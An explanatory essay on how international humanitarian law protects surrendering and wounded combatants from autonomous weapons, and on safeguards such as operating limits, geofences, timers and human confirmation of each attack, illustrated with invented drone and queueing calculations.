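# Safeguards that protect surrendering and wounded people from autonomous weapons

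## Who is protected, and how an autonomous attack unfolds

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs armed conflict, allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but forbids attacking anyone who is *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight"). This protects combatants who have surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or collapsed from wounds or sickness. A human soldier applies the rule by looking at the person targeted. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so sensors and software replace the soldier's observation. Safeguards are the technical and procedural measures that could keep such a weapon from breaking the rule.

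Many people would rather not have autonomous weapons at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote international humanitarian law, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, gives its legal reasons. No such treaty exists. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a UN review conference in November 2026 gave government experts two more years to develop an instrument, without settling whether it would be legally binding. Where states have not banned these weapons, existing law still governs every strike.

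### The rule and its conditions

The rule stands in Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and whose text the UN publishes. Under Article 41(2) a person is hors de combat in any of three situations:

1. the person is in the power of the opposing side, as a prisoner is;
2. the person clearly expresses an intention to surrender; or
3. unconsciousness, wounds or sickness have incapacitated the person, who therefore cannot mount a defence.

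In all three cases, people are protected only if they abstain from any hostile act and do not try to escape. A soldier with a shattered leg who keeps firing therefore remains a lawful target, and a prisoner who grabs a guard's rifle becomes one again. A soldier who retreats without surrendering also remains a lawful target.

Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, trace the same protection to customary law, which binds the parties in both civil wars and wars between states. Breaking the rule can be a war crime. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court refers to a combatant who has laid down arms or has no means of defence left. A Case Matrix Network guide to proving such crimes quotes the legal scholar Michael Cottier's view that this older wording describes a person hors de combat.

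Article 41(1) adds a test of knowledge by protecting anyone whom the attacker has recognised as hors de combat, and anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. The "should be recognized" part matters most for autonomous weapons. If a commander sends out a weapon that cannot detect raised hands, nobody may recognise a person's surrender before the weapon attacks. The question is then whether "the circumstances" include the commander's choice to send that weapon, or only what the weapon could sense. If they include only what it could sense, an attacker using a weapon with poorer sensors would have a lighter duty.

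The ICRC's reasoning supports the second reading. It holds that humans must make the legal assessment, and that with an autonomous weapon they can only do so before activation, so the commander must account at that point for every strike that might follow and for all reasonably foreseeable changes in the meantime. It is highly foreseeable that some soldiers under attack will surrender or be wounded. The ICRC also argues that using anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may, depending on the circumstances, breach Article 40 of the Protocol, which bans conducting hostilities on the basis that there shall be no survivors. It considers a breach most likely where a force uses such weapons in swarms or otherwise at scale.

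Jasutis and colleagues find no definitive list of signs that clearly express surrender. Laying down weapons and raising the hands is the sign most widely accepted in military manuals, but the commentary on the Protocol that Jasutis and colleagues quote accepts that a soldier taken by surprise may raise his arms while still carrying a weapon. The white flag is even less clear because, according to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to talk. The person surrendering must make their intention clear quickly, often under fire.

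The United States also requires that accepting the surrender be feasible. Jasutis and colleagues give the example of an anti-aircraft gun crew who fire at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks. The second aircraft cannot land and take them prisoner. Read broadly, this condition would leave the rule with no effect on drone attacks, because no small drone can take anyone prisoner. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 41(3), which requires a force to release prisoners it cannot evacuate, and so does not treat a lack of guards as permission to kill. The disagreement over feasibility affects whom a given military will think it has to spare.

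### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons can be simple. The ICRC counts landmines among them because a mine, once laid, goes off in response to its surroundings with no further human decision. Every autonomous weapon has a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data, such as a shape, a heat signature or a weight, that it treats as a target. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, develops this idea and uses the mine as its simplest example. A typical anti-personnel mine has the profile "anything that presses down with more than 10 kilograms", and a typical anti-vehicle mine has the same profile with a threshold of 150 kilograms. The designers meant these mines for soldiers and vehicles, but anything heavy enough sets them off.

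That gap between the profile and the intended target exists in every weapon of this kind. A narrow profile misses intended targets whose sensor data do not fit it closely enough, and a crude one also matches things nobody meant to hit. People hors de combat are especially difficult to exclude, because a soldier who has just surrendered has the same uniform, body heat and outline as a minute earlier. A profile of "enemy soldier" will still include him unless the designers add a condition that excludes him. In a policy note of November 2019, Article 36 doubts that anyone can write that condition adequately, because hors de combat status is fluid and calls for judgement in context. It also warns that the burden of proof may shift, so that people inside a danger zone are expected to show that they are not targets. The law already puts some of that burden on people who surrender, but it puts none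 on unconscious people, who could not meet it.

The degree of human involvement varies, and the arrangements are easiest to distinguish by what happens if the operator does nothing. Under human confirmation, the weapon attacks a particular individual only if a person approves. Under human supervision, a person watches and can stop the attack, but it goes ahead unless they intervene. In a third arrangement, a commander gives approval only at launch, and no one has a role after that.

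Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the first two to the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system explicitly includes operator-supervised weapons. A weapon that needs confirmation for each target falls outside the definition as long as that requirement holds.

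Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final call on each target. That human check depends partly on operating procedure, which can change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says that US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, however, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

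Attacks on people by fully autonomous weapons remain hard to document. The ICRC says that autonomous weapons are currently used mostly against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and that a human supervises almost every system in real time. Reported exceptions include the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. A 2021 UN report described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information often does not establish how far humans were involved in a given attack, so there is little evidence about safeguards in real use.

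### Why people differ from tanks

A commander who activates a weapon against enemy tanks can be fairly sure that whatever matches its target profile an hour later will still be a lawful target. Lawyers class tanks as military objectives by nature, and that classification rarely changes. But the ICRC points out that a soldier's status can change from lawful target to protected person "within seconds". Approval at launch is therefore a poor guide to whether a soldier will still be a lawful target at impact.

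The contrast has limits, because tank crews can surrender too. Jasutis and colleagues describe how a tank commander might do so by turning the main gun away and having the crew climb out. A weapon that only looks for tanks could kill that crew. Approval for an attack can also become outdated for reasons other than surrender. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers hunting them one by one. If the targets were soldiers instead of tanks, the swarm would have to handle both their scattering and any changes in their status, such as surrender or injury.

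Lawyers disagree about when an autonomous attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins when the weapon is activated, while others might say it begins when a particular person triggers the weapon. The ICRC's view has the advantage that a human is present at the start of the attack to make the assessment the law requires. On either view, whether Article 41 protects a person depends on their condition when the weapon reaches them.

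### One attack, from launch to aftermath

Military writers call an engagement a "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain", and engineers can automate its steps separately, from finding and tracking a target to the final homing (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2021). Suppose a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it strikes, flies at a steady 25 metres a second, and its camera first sees a soldier at 500 metres. If the drone flies straight at him and he stays put, it arrives in 500 ÷ 25 = 20 seconds. These figures are assumptions and describe no actual drone model.

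The attack starts well before those 20 seconds, at launch. A commander decides to send the drone over a stretch of trench and sets operating limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The drone then searches, comparing what its camera picks up with its target profile. At this stage it has not singled out any individual, and the operating limits are the only safeguard.

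At 500 metres, the drone detects something in its image that matches a target profile. It then selects the soldier as its target. A human should confirm the target at this stage, before the drone commits to the attack. A hold-fire default should also first apply here. This rule suspends an attack when defined signs appear, such as raised hands or a body lying still, until a human authorises it again.

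During the approach, every second spent deciding brings the drone 25 metres closer. Suppose the operator approves the attack at 450 metres, 18 seconds before impact, when the soldier is upright and armed. At 200 metres, with 8 seconds left, the soldier drops his rifle and puts up his hands. The approval was sound when the operator gave it, but it is now 10 seconds old. If no person or system checks the soldier's status again, the drone will kill a man who surrendered in plain view of its camera. The time since last check, meaning the interval between the last assessment of the person's status and the impact, will be 18 seconds.

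A re-verification, a new check between approval and impact, would catch the gesture if it took place at 125 metres, when the soldier's hands have been up for 3 seconds and 5 seconds remain. It would help him only if the system also had an abort, a way to end the attack by turning the drone away, steering it to empty ground or disarming the warhead. Human supervision can also work during this time if the operator still has a picture and a link. The legal duty to cancel an attack on someone who turns out to be protected applies in these seconds too. If the soldier raises his hands with one second left, probably no measure will help him, and it is doubtful that anyone "should" have recognised his surrender.

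The soldier might instead be wounded by someone else's fire during those 20 seconds. If he is unconscious, he makes no signal, and on camera he may look much like a man taking cover. The ICRC similarly says that laying down a weapon to surrender could look like preparing to shoulder it once a sensor has reduced both actions to movement data.

If the soldier survives the impact with incapacitating wounds, he is now hors de combat, but a second drone over the same trench may find him and match him to the same profile. Controls on re-attack, meaning a further strike on a person a weapon has already hit, apply at this stage. If the drone broke off its attack instead, someone has to tell the troops nearby that he is trying to surrender, and someone has to collect him. Until then, he stands in the open with his hands raised while other weapons may be searching for targets.

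### Two errors and three questions

A weapon that must distinguish protected people from lawful targets can make two kinds of error. A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person who was hors de combat. A false hold occurs when the weapon holds fire on a person who was still a lawful target. The term "wrongful engagement" describes an outcome and does not assign guilt. An attack on someone whose surrender nobody could have recognised is a wrongful engagement but does not breach Article 41.

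The two errors pull against each other, and simple arithmetic shows how. Of *N* people whom the weapon encounters, let a share *p* be hors de combat. Let *d* be the detection rate, the fraction of those people whom the system correctly identifies, and *f* the false alarm rate, the fraction of lawful targets whom it mistakes for protected people. If the weapon holds fire whenever the system raises an alarm and attacks otherwise, then:

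- wrongful engagements = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*)
- false holds = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f*

In an invented example, a weapon has 1,000 encounters, 5 per cent of them with people hors de combat, and it has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. It attacks 5 of the 50 protected people and spares 45. It also holds fire against 95 lawful targets, so about two in every three holds are mistaken. A commander who finds this intolerable could require stronger evidence before the weapon holds fire. If that cut the false alarm rate to 2 per cent and the detection rate to 70 per cent, mistaken holds would fall to 19, but attacks on protected people would triple to 15. Article 41 sets no acceptable ratio between these two errors and, unlike the rule on incidental harm to civilians, contains no clause that weighs a protected person's life against military advantage.

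False holds can still lead to deaths, because a soldier the drone spares may go on to shoot someone. They also encourage combatants to fake surrender or injury. Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by feigning surrender or incapacity, but combatants do it. In at least two ambushes in Iraq in 2003, Iraqis pretended to surrender and then opened fire on approaching US Marines. Jasutis and colleagues report that American soldiers afterwards became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not behave correctly while surrendering. The ambushes therefore also harmed Iraqis who later surrendered sincerely. Combatants could exploit a machine that always stops for the same gesture more reliably than they could exploit a nervous Marine.

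Three questions therefore apply to every safeguard. Can anyone build it with the sensors, computing power and radio links that a weapon of that size and price can carry? How much would it delay attacks, how much more ammunition and how many more operators would it require, and how often would it wrongly stop a lawful attack? Whom does it protect? For example, a rule against firing on people with raised hands may save a surrendering soldier 200 metres away but not the unconscious man beside him.

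## Limiting targets, time and area before launch

Limits on target type, area, duration and number of attacks are the earliest safeguard, and they work even if the weapon has no radio link and cannot recognise surrender. Each limit reduces the number of situations the commander has to foresee. But limits on area, duration or number of attacks cannot protect a soldier who raises his hands within the permitted area and time while he still matches the target profile.

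### Setting the limits and enforcing them

In a joint 2020 report, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC found that every autonomous weapon then in use let a human restrict where, when and for how long it operated, which types of target it attacked, and under what conditions.

The commander limits the target type by choosing a target profile, which can combine criteria such as heat, speed, electromagnetic emissions and image recognition. Programmers can also add a no-strike list of places or objects, such as hospitals. The list could include an aid post or a collection point for prisoners, but only if someone knew its location before launch.

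A geofence, a virtual boundary stored in the weapon's software, enforces the limit on area. The software compares the boundary with the navigation system's position estimate and blocks any attack outside the permitted area. It has to check the target's position as well as the weapon's, because a camera that can pick out a soldier at 500 metres may detect one well outside the area while the weapon is still inside it.

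A timer disables the weapon when the permitted time runs out. It is a poor substitute for a geofence because the weapon can travel far in that time. At 25 metres a second, the drone in the earlier example flies 15 kilometres in ten minutes and 540 kilometres in six hours.

An engagement counter stops the weapon after a set number of attacks. A one-way attack drone can attack only once, but a swarm needs either a shared count, which requires the drones to communicate, or a limit on its size. A counter limits the total harm but doesn't make any single attack safer. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 encounters, the weapon made 860 attacks, 5 of them on protected people. A cap of ten attacks would cut the expected number of wrongful attacks to about 0.06, but each attack would still have a roughly 1 in 170 chance of being wrongful.

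The weapon must also have a set response for when it reaches a limit. SIPRI reports that some existing weapons deactivate themselves, cancel the mission or self-destruct when they encounter a situation they were not programmed for. States have written similar requirements into treaties. A 1907 Hague convention requires free-floating contact mines to become harmless within an hour. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each able to self-destruct and self-deactivate.

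The ICRC (2019) pointed out in a paper for UN talks that civilian standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars also set strict requirements for operational constraints and for deactivation or a fail-safe. Unlike a robot arm, which is usually harmless once it stops, a drone that shuts down in flight falls to the ground with its explosive, so self-deactivation has to disarm the warhead as well as stop the motor.

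The ICRC's view is that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the legal duty to take all feasible precautions. The mechanism determines when the weapon stops, but the commander still has to judge everything it might hit before then.

### Why the time since last check matters

Suppose that soldiers in a collapsing position become hors de combat at a constant rate of *h* per hour. To find the chance that this happens to one particular soldier within *T* hours, divide *T* into many short slices. In each slice he has a high chance of staying a lawful target, and multiplying all those chances together gives e^(−*hT*). The chance that his status has changed before impact is therefore:

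1 − e^(−*hT*)

Here *T* is the time since the last check. For a weapon that searches for targets on its own, the last check is at best the commander's assessment at launch.

The table uses an illustrative value of 0.1 for *h*, which means that about one soldier in ten becomes hors de combat in the first hour. The last column also assumes that the soldiers' fates are independent.

| Time since last check | Chance that one soldier's status has changed | Chance that at least one of 30 has changed |
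|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 39% |
| 20 seconds | 0.06% | 1.7% |

A commander can use the same formula to set a timer. At this rate, a commander who would accept a 1 per cent chance of a change could allow about six minutes. If the position were collapsing ten times as fast, the limit would be 36 seconds. The time limit therefore has to depend on the state of the battle and be shortest when the enemy is breaking, which may be when a commander most wants to keep attacking.

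The formula's most serious omission is surrender prompted by the attack itself. It spreads changes evenly over time, but a soldier who sees a drone diving at him has a strong reason to surrender at that moment. If 2 in 100 soldiers did so, that would be more than 30 times the 0.06 per cent. A shorter timer would not protect them, because they would surrender in the last seconds, however recently someone had checked. The 20-second figure is therefore the least reliable in the table.

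Soldiers also tend to surrender in groups, often on an officer's order, so the last column overstates how often at least one soldier has changed status. But when a change does occur, a swarm may encounter a whole platoon surrendering at once.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) points out in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that the risk of striking someone who has surrendered does not grow in proportion to time, because captors eventually take such people away. Suppose that troops or medics collect people who are hors de combat after two hours on average, at a constant rate. After six hours, 55 per cent of the original soldiers are still fighting, 12 per cent are hors de combat and still there, and 33 per cent have gone. About 19 per cent of the people a drone found there would then be protected, compared with 45 per cent if nobody had been collected. Where drones attack a trench that no infantry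 can approach, the share stays at 45 per cent.

### Current practice

Militaries mostly aim the autonomous weapons in use today at objects and supervise them in real time. Supervised weapons include the rapid-firing guns that ships use against incoming missiles and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out, and many are fixed in place.

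SIPRI adds that air-defence units use radar and radio to warn civilian aircraft and ships away while the weapon is active. Robotic sentry guns can detect and track people, but at the time of SIPRI's report they handed control to a human before firing.

Weapons that have shot down missiles safely for decades offer little evidence that operating limits would protect soldiers who are hors de combat, because missiles cannot surrender. Keeping civilians out of the area does not protect these soldiers, since a front-line trench may contain wounded men but no civilians. SIPRI accepts that a judgement made at launch can remain valid for targets such as warships, but concludes that users need to be able to supervise and intervene where a target's status could change after activation.

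The ICRC reports that militaries are also loosening these limits by using autonomous weapons against more types of targets and in more situations. These weapons include loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Militaries are also developing swarms and quickly adding artificial intelligence to targeting.

### Restricting the target type

A weapon that attacks only objects will not target most soldiers. If its target profile is "tank", infantry surrendering in a trench 300 metres from the nearest vehicle are in little danger from it, even if it cannot recognise their surrender.

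The crew of the tank is less safe. Suppose a missile has set the tank on fire and three soldiers are climbing out, one of them badly burned. An autonomous anti-tank drone arrives a minute later. The tank still has the shape of a tank, and its heat signature may be stronger than before, so the drone attacks and kills all three.

The law does not protect these soldiers merely because they have left the vehicle. A crew member who runs for cover with a rifle remains a lawful target, while the burned man is protected if his wounds leave him unable to defend himself. All three might have been in even more danger if they had been trying to surrender. Sparrow notes that surrendering crews typically turn the gun away, climb out and stand on or beside the vehicle, which puts them within the blast of any weapon aimed at the tank.

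An attacker might argue that the drone's target was the tank and that the crew's deaths were incidental. The Protocol's rule against excessive incidental harm mentions only civilians and civilian objects, so it does not expressly cover the crew. The attacker's argument is weakest when the whole crew has surrendered with the vehicle, because the tank then poses no threat that would justify destroying it while they are on top of it.

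A narrower target profile could help protect crews who are surrendering or wounded. Sparrow thinks it plausible that machines could recognise a reversed turret and open hatches as signs of surrender. Designers could also exclude vehicles that are already burning. This would sacrifice little military advantage, since a burning tank is usually out of action, though crews might light decoy fires to exploit the rule.

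John Canning, an early and influential figure in the US debate, proposed stricter limits on what autonomous weapons could attack: only other uncrewed systems, only forces that were firing at the time, or only the enemy's weapons, not the people holding them. Sparrow objects that militaries would have little reason to build autonomous weapons that could attack only each other. He also doubts that a strike powerful enough to disable an artillery piece or a tank gun could reliably spare its crew.

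Canning's firing-only rule is the most useful of these for protecting people. It limits targets to people firing a weapon, which excludes anyone who is unconscious or has their hands up, without the system having to recognise either condition. Sparrow replies that enemy soldiers would stop shooting whenever a drone was near, as the law allows. He grants that a weapon able to stop enemy fire by circling overhead would be valuable, but it could not attack troops who were moving or holding a position without firing. The rule also does not protect a soldier who fires when the drone is 20 seconds away and drops his rifle before it arrives.

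### Tight leashes, long leashes and choice of domain

Sparrow distinguishes autonomous weapons by their opportunity to act independently between release and impact. A weapon on a tight leash travels fast or over a short distance and chooses among a few targets that a human is already watching. The person launching it can first check whether any of them is surrendering. A weapon on a long leash may search for hours and attack targets that nobody had singled out at launch. An example is an uncrewed submarine sent to sink all military shipping across a wide area.

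Sparrow's model for a tightly restricted autonomous weapon is the torpedo. Unclassified figures suggest that a US Mk 48 can run for up to 40 minutes at maximum range, long enough for the target ship to surrender. He argues that if the ship surrendered and the torpedo could not be recalled, the sinking would be a tragedy but not a war crime, provided the ship was a lawful target and gave no sign of surrendering when the torpedo was launched.

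Judging by the formula, this analogy does not carry over easily to soldiers. At the rate assumed above, a soldier would have a 6 per cent chance of becoming hors de combat within 40 minutes. Crews seldom surrender a warship in any given 40 minutes, so the same delay carries far less risk at sea. The risk therefore depends on the rate at which a target's status changes multiplied by the length of the delay, and a ten-minute flight towards a trench where the defence is collapsing may carry more risk than a torpedo's run.

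Sparrow considers the view that letting a weapon operate for longer or over a wider area is acceptable if the overall chance of hitting a surrendered target is low enough. One objection is that the duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular person under attack. Estimating that the weapon will probably not hit anyone who has surrendered is different from checking whether that person has. Another objection is that sending a weapon to which nobody can surrender may in effect be an order to leave no survivors, which is close to the ICRC's argument under Article 40. The strength of this second objection depends on whether the rule requires attackers to preserve the chance to surrender or only forbids them to deny it deliberately. Combatants do not normally have to offer that chance before attacking.

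Sparrow also argues from the size of the target set, which is everyone the weapon could strike under its targeting criteria. If launching the weapon counts as attacking all of them, the chance of attacking someone who has surrendered grows with the size of the set, however well the weapon recognises surrender. In the table, the chance that at least one of 30 soldiers has changed status after ten minutes is 39 per cent. But the drone strikes only one of them, and the chance that his status has changed is 1.7 per cent. It seems odd to say that the commander attacked all 30, so the argument works better for a swarm that could strike the whole platoon.

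*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of autonomous weapons, argues that the law regulates how people use weapons and does not prohibit a weapon because it makes someone's status hard to determine. A pilot strafing a trench is less able than an infantryman inside it to see who is wounded, and the law does not require him to see as well. Under the Rendulic rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, a court judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. On this view, even a weapon with very limited sensors may sometimes be lawful for a critical mission.

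This is a good argument against a blanket rule, but it does not justify loose limits on an autonomous weapon. A commander who sets a weapon to operate for six hours over a collapsing enemy position does not know which soldiers will surrender, but knows that many probably will. That knowledge is information reasonably available at launch. The article concedes that autonomous weapons without limits on time and area could pose grave risks over large areas.

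Critics of allowing autonomous weapons to operate long after launch compare them to landmines, which also strike long after anyone has checked the target. Sparrow notes the counter-argument that anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines are lawful even though they cannot recognise surrender. He says he remains conflicted because he cannot dismiss the intuition that it is wrong to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target has surrendered.

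Sparrow thinks that confining autonomous weapons to particular domains offers the best prospect of using them without ethical controversy over surrender. Submarines surrender by underwater telephone or by surfacing and flying a white flag. The US CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo, targeted only submerged submarines, so a submarine that surfaced to surrender would no longer match its target profile. Surface ships use flags and lights that machines can read fairly well. Sparrow says there is no widely agreed method of surrender in aerial combat, though *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* states that aircraft can signal surrender by waggling their wings.

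Sparrow thinks surrender is hardest to recognize when the targets are infantry or irregular fighters in cities and jungles. For weapons aimed at people, his domain limit therefore comes close to the ban the ICRC wants. He also considers having troops carry electronic surrender beacons, but thinks these would only partly solve the problem.

### What the limits cost

Limits on time reduce range. If a ten-minute timer starts at launch, the example drone cannot reach a trench 20 kilometres away, because the flight takes more than 13 minutes. An operator can instead fly the drone to the trench, look at the trench again, and then activate the autonomous mode, so that the timer covers only the search and attack. This requires a working radio link until the autonomous mode is activated, but not afterwards.

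Time limits also prevent a weapon from operating autonomously for long periods. Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition that targets enemy radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. A military that wanted six hours of continuous autonomous coverage in ten-minute periods would need 36 activations. If each drone could be activated only once, it would need 36 drones instead of one.

The loss of surprise is harder to measure. A final check by a scout drone may warn the people below, and launching from close by exposes the crew. An enemy who learns the limits can also wait until the timer expires or move just outside the boundary.

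### How the limits fail

A geofence reflects the front line at the time someone drew it. Suppose a commander draws one around an enemy trench at nine in the morning and gives a drone six hours to attack inside it. Friendly infantry capture the trench at ten and disarm eight prisoners. The trench is still inside the geofence, and the prisoners are still in enemy uniform. Unless someone can cancel the mission by radio, the prisoners and their captors remain at risk until three in the afternoon.

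Errors in position can have the same effect. If a drone loses satellite navigation and its position estimate drifts by an assumed 2 per cent of the distance flown, it will be 300 metres off after 15 kilometres, which could put it over the wrong trench. A commander can allow for this by moving the boundary inwards, but a 300-metre margin on every side of a one-kilometre square leaves only 16 per cent of the area. The ICRC also warns of spoofing, in which an enemy feeds a weapon false signals. False position signals could make a drone treat forbidden ground as permitted.

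Units may also relax the limits under pressure. A unit that is short of drones and under assault has reason to extend a timer from ten minutes to an hour, which at the assumed rate raises the chance of a change from 1.7 to 9.5 per cent. Engineers can build a maximum into the weapon, but only if the military ordering it wants one. SIPRI recommends procedures that spread decisions across several people, not just the operator. A similar procedure could require a unit to get approval from higher command before relaxing a limit, though a headquarters facing the same assault might readily give it.

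Landmines are the nearest precedent for limits on weapons that their victims trigger. States agreed restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could remain active. By 1997 most states had decided that these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and chose to ban them. SIPRI judges that warning signs and fences were ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians. Unlike mines, drones run out of fuel or battery power within hours. The precedent is therefore a stronger argument against relying on marked areas than against relying on timers.

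## Requiring a human to confirm each attack on a person

Human confirmation can protect a soldier who surrenders within the operating limits, because an operator has to look at him and approve the attack before the weapon may strike.

### The procedure

When the drone's software finds someone who matches the target profile, it sends a request to an operator. The request should contain a live picture that marks the person clearly enough to distinguish him from people nearby, and it should state how old the picture is. It should also show any sign of surrender or injury the software has detected, such as raised hands, a rifle on the ground or a body that has not moved. The operator approves or refuses the attack, and the drone does not attack if the operator does not answer. An approval covers only that person and expires after a set time, after which the drone has to send a new request.

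These steps are hard to complete in the 20 seconds of the earlier example. If the operator takes 15 seconds to decide, a drone flying straight at the soldier will be 125 metres away, 5 seconds from impact. The operator in that example approved the attack at 450 metres, only two seconds after the soldier came into view. That may be enough time to see an armed man, but it is hardly enough to look for signs that he is giving up. A military that wants a considered decision must have the drone circle or hover while it waits, which drains the battery and gives the enemy time to shoot it down. The wait also gives the soldier time to hear the drone and surrender before anyone approves an attack.

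The operator also needs a picture clear enough to show whether a person is surrendering or wounded. For example, a camera with an assumed 60-degree field of view and an assumed image width of 1,920 pixels covers a strip 577 metres wide at a range of 500 metres. A man 1.8 metres tall would be about 6 pixels high in that image and his raised arm less than one pixel thick, so the operator would see only an indistinct shape. Tenfold zoom would make him about 60 pixels high but narrow the view to 58 metres.

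An approval has to last long enough for the drone to reach its target. A drone that receives approval at 450 metres needs 18 seconds to reach the soldier, so a 10-second approval would expire while it was still 200 metres away. A ten-minute approval would allow an attack based on very old information. About 25 seconds would suit this drone. The expiry time limits how old the operator's judgement can be, but it cannot detect a surrender. A drone whose approval expires mid-approach also needs a way to break off.

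### Approving a person, a group, an area or a class

The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is looser than a requirement that a human confirm each attack. According to CNAS, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if a human has selected either individual targets or "specific target groups". The CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, is an example of group selection. It releases 40 small munitions over a cluster of vehicles in an area of roughly 460 by 150 metres, and each munition selects its own armoured vehicle to attack.

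Selecting a group works less well with people. Suppose an operator approves an attack on ten soldiers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being hors de combat. There is then about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is protected. An operator who notices a man with his hands up could approve an attack on only the others, but the weapon would then have to keep telling him apart from them as they all moved.

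A human who approves attacks across an area doesn't get even a brief look at the group being attacked. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. A data link could have let a human decide, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities, so the military dropped the weapon.

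Approving a class, such as "enemy soldiers", adds nothing to the target profile. Approving an area or a class sets operating limits, and calling it confirmation hides the fact that nobody has looked at the person who will be attacked. US policy does not require a human to approve or supervise each attack. UN negotiators use phrases such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but such a phrase does not by itself settle which kind of approval is enough.

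### How many requests an operator can handle

An operator who takes 15 seconds per decision can answer at most four requests a minute. Ten drones that each send one request a minute create 150 seconds of work every minute. Two and a half operators could in theory keep up, but requests arrive at irregular intervals.

The table shows what happens when several operators share one queue. It uses Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, and assumes that requests arrive at random, ten a minute on average, and that review times vary around an average of 15 seconds.

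| Operators | Share of time each is busy | Average wait before anyone looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | keeps growing |
| 3 | 83% | 21 seconds |
| 4 | 63% | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | under 1 second |

With three operators, the average request waits longer than the drone would need to fly to the target, even though three look sufficient on paper. A fourth operator nearly eliminates the wait. Approvals that expire quickly add to the load. If half the approvals expire before the drone can attack, and each expired approval leads to one new request, ten requests a minute become fifteen, and even four operators would struggle to keep up.

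Having drones send requests less often also shortens the wait. If each drone sends one request every five minutes, a single operator is busy half the time and requests wait about 15 seconds. The drones then make fewer attacks, which matters little when they are watching a quiet trench but a great deal during an enemy assault.

The simplest remedy for overload is to let unanswered requests lapse. An operator who receives ten requests a minute can answer at most four, and the other six end without an attack. The military loses those attacks, but the overload does not endanger surrendering soldiers. This is the strongest argument for treating an unanswered request as refused. Under human supervision, where an attack proceeds unless someone intervenes, the same overload would let six attacks a minute proceed without review.

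But the rule works only if commanders accept that some requests will lapse. An operator can get through all ten by spending 6 seconds on each, and has a reason to do so if a commander complains about missed targets. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) similarly argues that doctrine and command climate determine whether people see exercising judgement as an obligation or a hindrance. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a pilot who, rushing to choose from a list of AI-nominated targets, fails to notice that one is unlawful. Software could keep the approve button inactive for the first few seconds, which would prevent the fastest approvals but would not ensure that the operator examines the request.

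### Do operators notice what the machine has missed?

Confirmation adds protection only if the operator catches mistakes that the software has made. Let *c* be the share of missed cases that the operator catches. The earlier formula then becomes:

wrongful engagements = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *c*)

In the invented example of 1,000 encounters, the system missed 5 of 50 protected people. An operator who catches four of these errors reduces the wrongful attacks from five to one, while an operator who approves every request prevents none. The share of the system's misses that the operator catches, *c*, is probably lower than the operator's general accuracy, because an image that the software misclassifies, such as one of a wounded man half hidden by a trench wall, is often hard for a person to interpret too.

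The best-known warning about deferring to automated systems comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification. It describes a cascade of human and machine errors in which a decision aid was wrong and established practice favoured the automated settings. The accidents show how deference can kill, but they are weak evidence of how often an operator watching a soldier would defer, because Patriot crews have very little time to respond to missiles and the system can also run in a mode where people only supervise.

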